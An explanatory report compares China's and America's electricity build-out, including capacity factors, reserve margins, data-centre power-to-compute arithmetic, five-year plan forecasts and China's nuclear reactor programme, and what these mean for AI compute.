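# China's electricity and nuclear build-out and what it means for competition in AI compute

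## How electricity becomes AI compute

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT run on large numbers of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity. China generates more electricity than any other country and builds power stations much faster than the United States. In 2025 it generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. The United States leads in chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the processors that most leading models run on, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Executives, officials and analysts disagree about which advantage matters more for producing "compute", the computing power available to AI.

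OpenAI's name for China's lead in electricity, the "electron gap", has caught on. The term appears in the company's September policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), and in a letter that Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, sent to the White House science office a month later. Lehane (2025) wrote that China added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States. The letter proposed a national target of 100 GW a year, with tax credits, federal loans and faster permits to help meet it. OpenAI used the slogan "Electrons are the new oil" for the same argument in a public post that day, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025).

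The 12% figure in these documents is easy to misread. In the September paper, it is the US share of global electricity growth. In the October letter, the same figure appears next to 51 GW, which is 12% of China's 429 GW.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI (now SpaceXAI) builds some of the largest AI data centres in the United States, said at Davos in January 2026 that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power," according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He thought the industry might be making "more chips than we can turn on" by the end of the year, except in China.

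Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, then chips, infrastructure (mainly data centres), models and applications. At a Washington event in December 2025, he said that China had twice as much energy as the United States but that the United States was "generations ahead" on chips (CSIS transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). A few months later, in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), he called energy "the binding constraint on how much intelligence the system can produce". A binding constraint is the scarcest input, the only one whose increase would by itself raise the total.

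The opposing claim is that China already has more power than its advanced chips can use, so the supply of those chips limits its AI.

None of the three is neutral. OpenAI was asking for public support, Musk's companies were planning large solar factories, and Huang argued in the same interview that Nvidia ought to compete in the Chinese market. They may still be right. Testing the claim requires some basic facts about electricity and how data centres use it.

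### Capacity, generation and the evening peak

The 429 GW in OpenAI's warning refers to capacity, the most power the new plants can produce at one moment. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, equates it with the needs of about a million American homes. Generation is the electricity that plants actually produce over a period, usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) for a whole country. A 1 GW plant running at full power all year would generate 8.76 TWh.

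Power plants don't run at full output all year. A plant's capacity factor is its actual generation divided by what it would generate if it did. A nuclear reactor might have a capacity factor of 90%, which yields about 7.9 TWh a year per gigawatt of capacity. A solar farm produces nothing at night and little under cloud, so its capacity factor might be 20%, which yields 1.75 TWh. Two countries can therefore add the same capacity and generate very different amounts of electricity.

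Musk made this correction at Davos by dividing China's solar capacity by four or five to get its steady equivalent, which implies a capacity factor of 20% to 25%. The method is sound, but his starting figure was too high. He put China's new solar at more than 1,000 GW a year, while The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk* reports that the country added 543 GW from all sources, including solar, in 2025.

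Generation figures don't show whether a grid can meet demand at every moment, including the peak. Firm capacity is the capacity that operators can count on at the hour of highest demand. The reserve margin is the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand.

Suppose a grid's demand peaks at 10 GW on a winter evening. It has 11 GW of gas and nuclear plants, all in working order, and 5 GW of solar panels. Installed capacity is 16 GW, but only the 11 GW of gas and nuclear is available after dark, so the reserve margin is 10%. If a data centre that needs 1 GW day and night connects to the grid, the peak rises to 11 GW and the margin falls to zero. The country could build another 5 GW of solar, which at a capacity factor of 20% would generate 8.76 TWh a year, as much as the data centre would use. The evening margin would still be zero unless the country also built batteries to store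 the daytime surplus for the night.

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) explains that grid operators generally decide whether a new customer can connect by comparing spare capacity with the customer's demand at the yearly peak. A country can therefore have plenty of electricity over the year and still lack the spare capacity at the peak to connect a new data centre.

### Where the power goes inside a data centre

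Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Power arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage in stages. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a conventional layout in which power crosses the campus at 34,500 volts and enters the computer halls at 480. Power supplies in the servers then convert it from alternating current to direct current, which chips run on. Every conversion loses a little energy as heat.

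The main AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia and others first made for video games. A server, or node, commonly holds eight of them, together with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In modern data centers, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates against the hardware, picks up the heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

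The rest of an AI data center uses more power than its GPUs do. Epoch AI calculated the shares for a data center at peak operation, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every watt that goes to the GPUs, another 0.53 watts go to the rest of the server and 0.21 to equipment such as the switches that connect servers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take a further 0.70. The total is 2.44 watts, of which the GPUs use about 41%.

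Engineers summarise the last item as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by its IT power, which is the power that reaches the computing equipment. The ideal is 1.0, and the GB200 example has a PUE of 1.4. Climate makes a large difference, since a site in a cold region can cool itself with outside air for much of the year, while one in a hot, humid region has to run chillers. Published figures are often annual averages, but the peak value matters more here because the grid connection has to cope with the hottest hours.

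Companies and analysts give data centre sizes in megawatts of either site power or IT power, which causes much confusion. A site with 1,000 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 1,200 MW from the grid.

### Training and inference

The chips do two kinds of work. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting it against a very large body of data. Inference runs the finished model for its users. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that one chatbot response takes around 10¹⁴. One training run therefore takes about as many calculations as a trillion responses. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to Song and colleagues, and at that rate they would send a trillion in about a year.

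Training is a difficult load for a power system to supply. A large run can last for months, and Newkirk and colleagues report that nodes average 70% to 80% of their rated maximum power throughout. The load is nearly flat from hour to hour, so it needs as much supply at night as during the day. But a node's draw can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and because all the nodes in a run work in step, they jump together. Operators need batteries or similar equipment to keep those swings from disturbing the grid.

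Inference consists of many small jobs. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents, which work through long tasks, use much more. An operator can spread inference over many sites, and demand rises and falls with the users' day. AI companies also use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, a third use that the division into training and inference tends to hide.

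### From site power to compute

The chain from the grid to the model fits in one line:

**compute = (site power ÷ PUE) × compute per watt of IT power × utilisation**

The number of chips available limits how much compute a given supply of electricity can produce. Compute can be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, and newer chips count for more than one. Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into useful work, is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

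A site with 1 GW from the grid can power about 760,000 H100s, based on Newkirk and colleagues' model. In that model, a node of eight H100s draws at most 8.5 kilowatts (kW), or 1.06 kW per chip, so 100,000 chips need about 106 MW of IT power. Adding a 5% safety margin and cooling for the hottest hours, at an implied PUE of about 1.17, brings the design load to roughly 131 MW, or 1.31 kW of site power per chip.

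An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would perform about 3 × 10²⁰ a second and finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about four days. In practice, companies train on part of their hardware for longer and keep the rest for experiments and customers, but the estimate gives an idea of what a gigawatt can do. The site would use around 7 TWh a year, since nodes average 7.3 kW rather than 8.5 kW.

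The number of H100s a 1 GW site can power depends on its overheads. Multiplying the chip's rated 700 watts by Epoch AI's factor of 2.44 gives 1.7 kW per chip, or only about 585,000 chips. The two estimates agree almost exactly on how much power a server draws, but differ on the equipment outside the servers and on cooling, where Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4. A reasonable range for a 1 GW site is therefore 600,000 to 750,000 H100s, and good cooling accounts for much of the difference.

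The two sides of the argument disagree about the cap. If the site's owner can get only 200,000 H100s, they draw about 260 MW and the remaining 740 MW goes unused. Doubling the power supply would add no compute. Sceptics of the electron gap believe China is in this position. If the owner instead has a million H100s, the site can power only about 760,000 of them, and the other 240,000 or so sit idle, as Musk predicted would happen to companies outside China. The formula allows for both cases, and which one applies in a given country and year is an empirical question.

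Compute per watt varies a lot between chips. In March 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Amazon's own chips, had about 910 MW of IT power and 690,000 H100e. Colossus 2, Musk's site in Tennessee, runs newer Nvidia chips. It had 946 MW in June, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, which would be nearly 60% more compute than New Carlisle from 4% more power. These are outside estimates, so some of the difference may be error. An owner with spare power can use less efficient chips, as Huawei does in China, provided there are enough of them.

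### How much power AI uses now

At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the number of chips sold by the five largest AI chip makers by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the site. The estimate assumes that every chip sold is running at full power, so actual use is lower. Epoch AI also estimated that roughly 15 million H100e of chips had been delivered by late 2025. That works out at 2 kW of site power per H100e, more than in the worked example, partly because the total includes older and less efficient chips.

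If all 30 GW ran continuously, it would consume about 263 TWh a year, or about 2.5% of what China generated in 2025. All data centres, including those unrelated to AI, used 416 TWh in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects 946 TWh by 2030 in the base case that Song and colleagues cite. These amounts are modest on a national scale, but they are difficult for power companies because so much of the demand is new and arrives in a few places at once.

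Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre by IT power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, from 237 MW at a Google site in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. By November 2026 New Carlisle had taken the lead with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more than the city of San Diego's average draw of roughly 800 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI infers many of these numbers from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

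Compute at the largest site has grown faster still, doubling every seven months. Record power grows about 2.3-fold a year and record compute about 3.3-fold, which implies that compute per watt at the frontier improves by a little over 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar figure, about 40%, for the efficiency of AI hardware in general. Better chips therefore account for part of the growth in compute, but most of it comes from using more electricity.

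Every site that has held the power record since 2024 is in the United States. Epoch AI covers other countries less thoroughly, so it could have missed a large Chinese site, though a gigawatt campus is hard to hide from satellites.

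## How fast China adds generating capacity, compared with other countries

China generated 10,575 TWh of electricity in 2025, 4.8% more than the year before, and ended the year with 3,891 GW of generating capacity, up 16.1%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The National Energy Administration, which regulates the sector, counted 543 GW of capacity added that year. The China Electricity Council, the industry association, reported about 550 GW in its annual report. Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026) reproduces that report in machine translation.

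The United States added 53 GW of capacity, its largest total since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That total includes 15 GW of batteries but leaves out small rooftop solar systems. China's official total includes rooftop solar but excludes the batteries it added, about 62 GW.

| | Generation in 2025 (TWh) | Capacity at end of 2025 (GW) | Capacity added in 2025 (GW) |
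|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,575 | 3,891 | 543 |
| United States | about 4,400 | about 1,300 | 53 |
| European Union | about 2,800 | about 1,200 | about 80 |
| India | about 2,000 | about 500 | about 50 |

The Chinese figures and the American additions are official. The figure for American generation comes from the 2.4 to 1 ratio given earlier, and the rest are rough estimates, useful only for comparing sizes. India's grid is much smaller than China's, but it grew by roughly a tenth, which is closer to China's growth rate than the American rate is.

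China has added more generating capacity since 2021 than the United States has in its history, The Business Times reported. By May 2026, China's total capacity had reached 4,010 GW. An official at China Southern Power Grid said this was more than the combined capacity of the United States, the EU, India, Japan and Russia, according to 星岛头条's *AI生成5秒视频等同充满10部手机 国家能源局吁节约用电* (2026).

### The five-year plan and the 3.4-terawatt projection

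Forecasts for the next five years differ by a factor of more than two. The government's June 2026 energy plan, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划*, puts total capacity at 5,400 GW in 2030, about 1,500 GW more than at the end of 2025, or 300 GW a year. A few months earlier, the research firm BloombergNEF projected that China would add more than 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times as much as the United States. That averages more than 680 GW a year, well above the 2025 record.

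One reason for the gap is that China can exceed the plan's figure, which the plan labels "expected" rather than "binding". China has exceeded such figures before. In 2020 President Xi Jinping set a goal of 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and China had about 1,400 GW by the end of 2024.

The other reason is that BloombergNEF published its projection just after a record year, and solar construction has slowed sharply since. China added 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, down 54% from 240 GW a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026), which mentions disruption from new pricing rules for renewable electricity. The government also expects a slower pace. Its renewables plan aims for 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030, according to Patel and Liu's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’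 for renewables mean for climate change?* (2026). That means adding about 190 GW a year, less than half of what China added in 2025. China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for renewables shifts focus from capacity to consumption* argues that absorbing the output is now harder than building the plants.

So far 2026 falls between the two forecasts. In July the Electricity Council expected China to add about 400 GW over the full year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Capacity had risen by only about 270 GW by the end of October, so reaching 400 GW would take about 130 GW more in the last two months. A late surge would not be unusual, since China had added about 445 GW by the end of November 2025, according to Xu and Wong's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained*, which leaves nearly 100 GW of that year's total for December.

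### How China builds so much

State-owned companies build most of China's new generating capacity. Five large state groups dominate generation, and state companies run the grids. The government sets goals in five-year plans, and provinces and companies turn the plans into projects.

These companies borrow easily, which is partly why a Chinese rating agency expects power producers to stay financially sound (盛, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *中国电力生产行业展望*). They can also accept low returns. In 2025 the three grid companies made a profit of 155 billion yuan on revenue of 4.95 trillion, a margin of about 3%. Power companies invested 4.7 trillion yuan in new plants between 2021 and 2025, 2.6 times as much as in the previous five years.

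Much of this investment comes before the demand exists. State Grid's chairman, Zhang Zhigang, wants investment "moderately ahead of demand", according to *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026). David Fishman, an electricity analyst at the consultancy The Lantau Group, contrasts this with the United States, where most private investors want their money back in three to five years but a power project can take a decade. The Chinese state accepts that some projects will fail, he says in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025).

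China also makes the equipment. Its factories produced 833 GW of solar cells in 2025, more than two and a half times what the country installed. They made 371 GW of power generation equipment, 38% more than the year before. China has about 60% of the world's capacity for making transformers.

China's power build-out began for reasons other than AI. Industry and construction use 64% of the country's electricity, and total consumption grew by an average of 6.6% a year from 2021 to 2025 as factories, cars and buildings switched to electric power. Officials expect demand to grow by another 600 TWh a year until 2030, which they compare to adding three Shanghais annually. Computing accounts for about 100 TWh, or 17%, of that annual increase, and upgrades in traditional industry for about 37%, according to 聯合新聞網's *新興產業推升需求 陸每年新增三個上海用電量*.

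BloombergNEF's estimate for computing is much lower, with data centres accounting for 6% of Chinese demand growth between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States. The official figure may cover more kinds of computing, or officials may expect computing to grow faster. Recent growth is more consistent with the higher figure. Internet data services used 89 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 41% on a year earlier, according to 經濟通's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). That was only 1% of the country's electricity consumption.

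### What the new plants actually produce

The usual comparison of 543 GW against 53 GW uses nameplate capacity, which is the plants' rated maximum output. Average output over a year is a better measure because most of the capacity China adds is solar.

According to official statistics, Chinese solar generated 1,173 TWh in 2025 from capacity that averaged about 1,045 GW, taking the midpoint between the start and end of the year. Running at full output all year, that capacity would have generated about 9,150 TWh, so its capacity factor was 13%. The table uses the same method for the other sources and applies the capacity factors to the capacity that China added.

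| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 40 |
| Wind | 119 | 22% | 26 |
| Thermal (mostly coal) | 91 | 48% | 44 |
| Hydropower | 13 | 38% | 5 |
| Nuclear | 2 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Total | 540 | 22% | about 117 |

The solar and wind additions are Energy Administration figures reported in PVTIME's *315GW+119GW*. The other additions are calculated from the growth rates in the statistical communiqué. The total is 540 GW rather than 543 GW, probably because some old plants closed during the year.

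China's 543 GW therefore averages about 117 GW of output. Musk's rule of thumb, dividing solar capacity by four or five, overestimates China's solar output, because a capacity factor of 13% means dividing by nearly eight. Many Chinese panels sit on roofs in the cloudy east, and grid operators sometimes have to switch solar farms off.

The American figure also shrinks, from 53 GW of capacity to about 12 GW of average output. Solar made up 27.2 GW of the capacity, and batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any, made up 15 GW. The other 10.8 GW was mostly wind and gas. The estimate assumes that solar runs at 25% of capacity and the other 10.8 GW at 45%, which is roughly typical for the United States. The solar industry's count, in SEIA's *U.S. Adds 43 GW of New Solar Capacity in 2025*, is higher because it also includes small systems. Using it would raise the average output to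 around 15 or 16 GW.

China added seven to ten times as much average output as the United States, depending on how one counts American solar. The ratio in nameplate capacity is ten. Nameplate figures greatly overstate how much electricity China gained, but they give a roughly accurate comparison because the United States also builds mainly solar and batteries.

The gap should narrow in 2026, because American developers plan to add 86 GW, or about 19 GW of average output on the same assumptions, and Chinese solar additions have fallen by half.

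The 44 GW for thermal plants assumes that new plants run as much as existing ones. But China's thermal generation fell slightly in 2025 even as thermal capacity grew, so the new plants added nothing to the total. Leaving them out reduces China's 117 GW to about 73 GW. Chinese generation actually rose by 488 TWh in 2025, an average of 56 GW. This was smaller than either estimate because many of the new plants ran for only part of the year and coal plants ran less.

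### Why China still builds coal plants

Coal supplied 49.7% of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, the Electricity Council reported, down from about 80% in the late 2000s. Thermal generation, which includes coal, gas and biomass, fell in 2025 for the first time in ten years, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026). Yet Global Energy Monitor's *繁荣与衰落2026* (2026) shows that companies are building coal plants faster.

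The two trends are compatible because China increasingly values coal plants for being available when needed. Solar meets a growing share of daytime demand, but on a windless winter evening the grid needs other plants, and China has little gas of its own. Coal is domestic, so it doesn't have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and plants can stockpile it. The government now pays coal plants for standing ready as well as for the power they sell. It also wants them to become more flexible. By 2030, for example, plants that supply both heat and power should be able to turn down below 40% of their capacity, which leaves more room for solar at midday.

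China is set to add more coal capacity. The government's plan for the power system, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, gives no coal target and calls for "reasonable control" of coal capacity. But it projects that non-fossil sources will make up 65% of the 5,400 GW of capacity in 2030. The other 35% would be 1,890 GW of fossil capacity, about 400 GW more than in 2025. That increase would average 80 GW a year, close to the current pace of building, though some of it will be gas.

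### How much of the capacity is spare

Fishman told Roytburg that China's national reserve margin has never fallen below 80% to 100%, while American regional grids typically operate with a margin of 15%. He argued that China therefore has at least twice the capacity it needs and treats data centres as a convenient way to use up the excess.

The two percentages measure different things, because the American 15% includes only firm capacity, while a Chinese margin of 80% or more is possible only if one counts all nameplate capacity, including solar panels that generate nothing at night. The table shows how the 2025 margin changes after removing capacity that may be unavailable on a summer evening. Peak demand that year was 1,508 GW.

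| Capacity counted | GW | Margin over peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| All nameplate capacity (2025 average) | 3,622 | 140% |
| Without solar | 2,577 | 71% |
| Wind at 10% of nameplate | 2,055 | 36% |
| Hydropower at half, thermal and nuclear less outages | 1,710 | 13% |

The outage rates of 7% to 8% come from the Electricity Council. The wind and hydropower shares are assumptions, and slightly more cautious ones (5% for wind, 40% for hydropower) would lower the margin to 9%. Batteries would raise the margin somewhat.

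The government's own figure is similar. The power-system plan puts supply adequacy at less than 1.1 in 2025 and sets a target of more than 1.1 by 2030, the only binding target of the plan's sixteen. Ge Ju, an official at the Energy Administration, said 1.1 means having 10% of supply capability left at peak demand, according to IT之家's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. By this measure, China's margin in 2025 was below 10%, lower than the one Fishman gives for American grids. The two countries' methods may differ in detail, but none of these figures supports a margin of 80%.

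China's series of regional power cuts between 2020 and 2022 is another reason to doubt the nameplate measure. According to Xu and Wong, these were the country's first large-scale blackouts in more than a decade. If Fishman's figure is right, they happened even though China had at least 80% more capacity than it needed throughout that period.

In September 2021, a coal shortage led to outages in several north-eastern provinces. Limits on mining had reduced the supply of coal and raised its price, while the government held down the price of electricity, so many plants lost money whenever they ran. In August 2022, a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan, which depends on it heavily, just as a heatwave increased the use of air conditioning, and the authorities ordered factories to shut.

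China has had few interruptions since. At the end of October 2026, its power plants held more than 210 million tonnes of coal, enough for 36 days, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：预计今年供暖季全国最高用电负荷将达 15.2 亿千瓦左右*. The grid also met a record summer peak of 1,557 GW, about twice the American peak. But in June an Energy Administration official expected supply to be tight in some eastern, central and southern provinces, which would have to rely on power from elsewhere, according to *为能源强国建设奠定坚实基础* (王, 2026).

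China's margin of firm capacity over peak demand is also growing much more slowly than its total capacity. In February the Electricity Council forecast that the 400 GW of new plants in 2026 would add only about 100 GW of "effective" capacity, roughly the expected increase in peak demand (廖, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). American developers plan to add 6.3 GW of gas and 24 GW of batteries that year. China is still well ahead in firm capacity, but growth in its peak demand could use up nearly all of what it adds.

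Fishman's argument is stronger for the rest of the year. China's thermal plants ran at 48% of capacity in 2025. If they had run at 75%, they would have produced about 400 GW more on average, over ten times what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of that year. This would mean burning much more coal, which Fishman called "not preferable". It also wouldn't help during the few dozen hours when the grid is stretched. A data centre could use the surplus without adding to the peak only if it cut its use or switched to batteries in those hours.

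Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, which The Business Times describes as more than three times the world's data centre demand. As a rough check, the power-system plan implies about 48 GW more nuclear, 120 GW more hydropower and pumped storage, and 80 GW of new grid batteries that can help at the peak, in addition to the 400 GW of fossil plants. With the same discounts as in the table, and the batteries counted in full, that is about 550 GW of firm capacity. Adding the 2025 margin of at most 150 GW gives up to about 700 GW, from which five years of growth in peak demand must be subtracted.

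Chinese forecasts have peak demand growing by 80 to 100 GW a year, which would leave 200 to 300 GW of spare capacity in 2030. But the summer peak rose by only about 50 GW in 2026, and at that rate more than 400 GW would be spare. Goldman's number is possible if demand grows slowly and China builds all the coal plants. New customers could not use all of that capacity, because a grid with a peak near 2,000 GW needs to keep 200 GW in reserve just to meet the government's 10% target.

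AI needs far less than any of these amounts. Officials expect computing to add 100 TWh of demand each year, which is an average load of about 11 GW. China can meet that from the roughly 100 GW of firm capacity it adds annually, if other demand doesn't use it up first and the power reaches the places where companies build data centres.

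## China's reactor programme and how much AI it could power

Nuclear reactors suit AI data centres because they run almost continuously, as large training runs do, and nearly all of their capacity counts as firm. China is building about as many reactors as the rest of the world combined.

According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*, China has 65 reactors connected to the grid, with a total net capacity of 65.1 GW. Another 38 are under construction, with a total gross capacity of 43.3 GW. Unlike net capacity, gross capacity includes the few per cent of output that the plants themselves use.

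Other counts differ slightly. In November 2026 the state-run Global Times reported in *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction* that China had 64 reactors in operation, with 68.6 GW of gross capacity, and 56 more under construction or waiting to start. Tianwan 7, in Jiangsu province, entered commercial operation on 1 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026). That brings the Chinese count to 65 reactors and nearly 70 GW. The Chinese count also suggests that about 17 reactors have been approved but have not had their first concrete poured.

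The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed lower numbers in May, with 60 reactors operating (58.7 GW) and 36 under construction. EIA's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026) uses this count. The IAEA's database seems to lag, since it listed only six Chinese construction starts for 2025, while the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) lists nine.

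The State Council, China's cabinet, decides which reactors go ahead. Lin (2026), in *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion*, counts 49 approvals since 2022 (about ten a year), including eight on 31 July 2026.

Despite this construction, reactors generated only 4.3% of China's electricity in 2025, or 450 TWh. The share peaked at 5.0% in 2021 and then fell four years in a row, according to the Australian news site RenewEconomy, because other sources grew faster.

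The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* reports that the government is targeting 110 GW of nuclear capacity by 2030. China missed its last two nuclear targets. It had about 50 GW in 2020 against a target of 58 GW, and about 62 GW in 2025 against a target of 70 GW.

### How other countries compare

| | Operating | Under construction | Recent build time | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
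| China | 65 (65 GW) | 38 (43 GW) | 5–6 years | about $2,500 |
| United States | 94 (97 GW) | 0 | 11 years | about $15,000 |
| France | 57 (63 GW) | 0 | 17 years | over $10,000 |
| Russia | 34 (28 GW) | 7 (5 GW) | about 8 years | $2,000–3,000 |
| South Korea | 26 (26 GW) | 4 (6 GW) | about 10 years | $2,000–3,000 |
| India | 24 (8 GW) | 8 (7 GW) | 14 years | $2,000–3,000 |

The reactor counts and capacities come from the World Nuclear Association. The costs for Russia, South Korea and India are rough estimates based on planning figures from around 2020 rather than finished plants. The build times outside China come from one or two recent reactors in each country, so they are weak evidence of what a steady programme could achieve.

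The United States generated 786 TWh of nuclear electricity in 2025, still far more than China. But its only reactors begun and finished this century, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took 11 years and cost $35 billion, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*. France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, took 17 years. China overtook France in capacity in the summer of 2026, according to IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026), and at its present pace it should pass the United States around 2030.

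Russia and South Korea also build reactors cheaply and, like China, have kept building the same few designs. The World Nuclear Association puts all three countries in its top group for readiness to build more. China's advantage over the other two is mainly that it builds more reactors. India has been building reactors for almost sixty years but has only 8 GW of nuclear capacity. Its latest reactor, Rajasthan 7, took 163 months to build, and the association thinks India is unlikely to reach its goal of 100 GW by 2047.

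Chinese and Russian designs account for 94% of the reactors that companies began building worldwide in the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

### From approval to first power

A Chinese reactor currently takes about seven years to go from government approval to full operation, and preparation starts before approval. The developer is usually China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), China General Nuclear (CGN) or State Power Investment Corporation, all state-owned. It submits feasibility studies to the China Atomic Energy Authority, a siting proposal to the National Nuclear Safety Administration and environmental studies to the environment ministry, and starts preparing the site. When the State Council approved new reactors at Jinqimen and Zhuanghe in July, CNNC was already at work there, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight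 more reactors*.

A developer can't start building the reactor itself until the State Council approves the project, and the council considers projects in batches, usually once or twice a year. Approval can take a long time. A state company was ready to pour concrete for the first CAP1400, a large Chinese design, in December 2014, but construction didn't begin until about June 2019, partly because of trouble with the coolant pumps of a related reactor.

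After the State Council approves a project, the safety administration issues a construction permit and the builder pours the "first concrete", the slab under the reactor building. The industry measures construction time from this pour, which can't stop once it has begun. At Zhaoyuan in Shandong province, CGN expected to pour 8,800 cubic metres in about 60 hours, according to Global Times' *China’s first Hualong-One nuclear power station fitted with cooling towers starts construction*.

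An approved project may wait more than a year for its first concrete. The State Council approved Taishan 3, in Guangdong, in April 2025, and CGN poured the first concrete 19 months later, on 25 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *CGN Starts Building Third Atomic Reactor at Taishan Nuclear Plant in China* (2026).

The remaining steps at Tianwan 7 were typical. Construction began in May 2021. At the end of 2025 engineers finished the hot tests, which bring the plant to operating temperature and pressure before nuclear fuel is loaded. They loaded the fuel in August 2026, started the chain reaction in late September and connected the reactor to the grid on 8 October. They then raised its power in stages. The reactor completed a 100-hour run at full power on 1 December, five years and seven months after construction began.

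Other recent reactors have been built slightly faster. Zhangzhou 2 took 62 months from first concrete to grid connection, and Changjiang 3, on the island of Hainan, took about 65. These are all designs the industry had built before. The first four AP1000s, which China built when the design from the American company Westinghouse was new, took about nine years each.

### Why a reactor costs 20 billion yuan

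Lin reports that the eight reactors approved in July will cost about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) each. For a 1.2 GW reactor, that is about 16,700 yuan, or $2,470, per kilowatt. The price in yuan has hardly changed in more than a decade. In 2013 the Chinese industry estimated 16,000 yuan per kilowatt for its first two AP1000s, according to the World Nuclear Association.

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, a 2025 Comment article in *Nature* by Liu, He and colleagues, uses public data to compare the cost of Chinese nuclear plants with that of American and French ones. The figures are adjusted for inflation and are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China they roughly halved and then stayed stable.

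Rising reactor costs in the West have been documented since at least 2010, when a peer-reviewed study by Arnulf Grubler in *Energy Policy* described the French programme as a case of "negative learning by doing", in which costs rose as engineers gained experience. The Chinese data are new and show that rising costs aren't inevitable.

The size of the gap is less certain. The construction channel The B1M cited the study for a cost of around $2 per watt in China and as much as $15 in the United States. The study's chart showed France's Flamanville 3 reactor at about $4 per watt, which was far too low. Liu and colleagues have since explained that they used the lowest published estimate, and that the French Court of Auditors put the cost at over $10 per watt in 2025.

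They also warn that exchange rates distort comparisons between countries, because wages and many materials are cheaper in China. At an exchange rate that corrects for this, about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, a Chinese reactor would cost nearly $4,800 per kilowatt. That is still about a third of the American figure, so low prices explain some but not most of China's advantage.

China now mainly builds reactors to three repeated designs. The most common is the Hualong One, a 1.2 GW reactor that CNNC and CGN developed after the government told them to merge their competing designs. Ten were in commercial operation in China and abroad by July 2026, and another 37 had approval. The CAP1000 is a Chinese version of the AP1000, and the CAP1400, or Guohe One, is a larger version of the CAP1000. The EIA reports that companies build reactors in batches of six to ten. They have also dropped designs that didn't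 fit this approach. The Taishan plant has two French EPRs, but its third and fourth reactors will be Hualong Ones.

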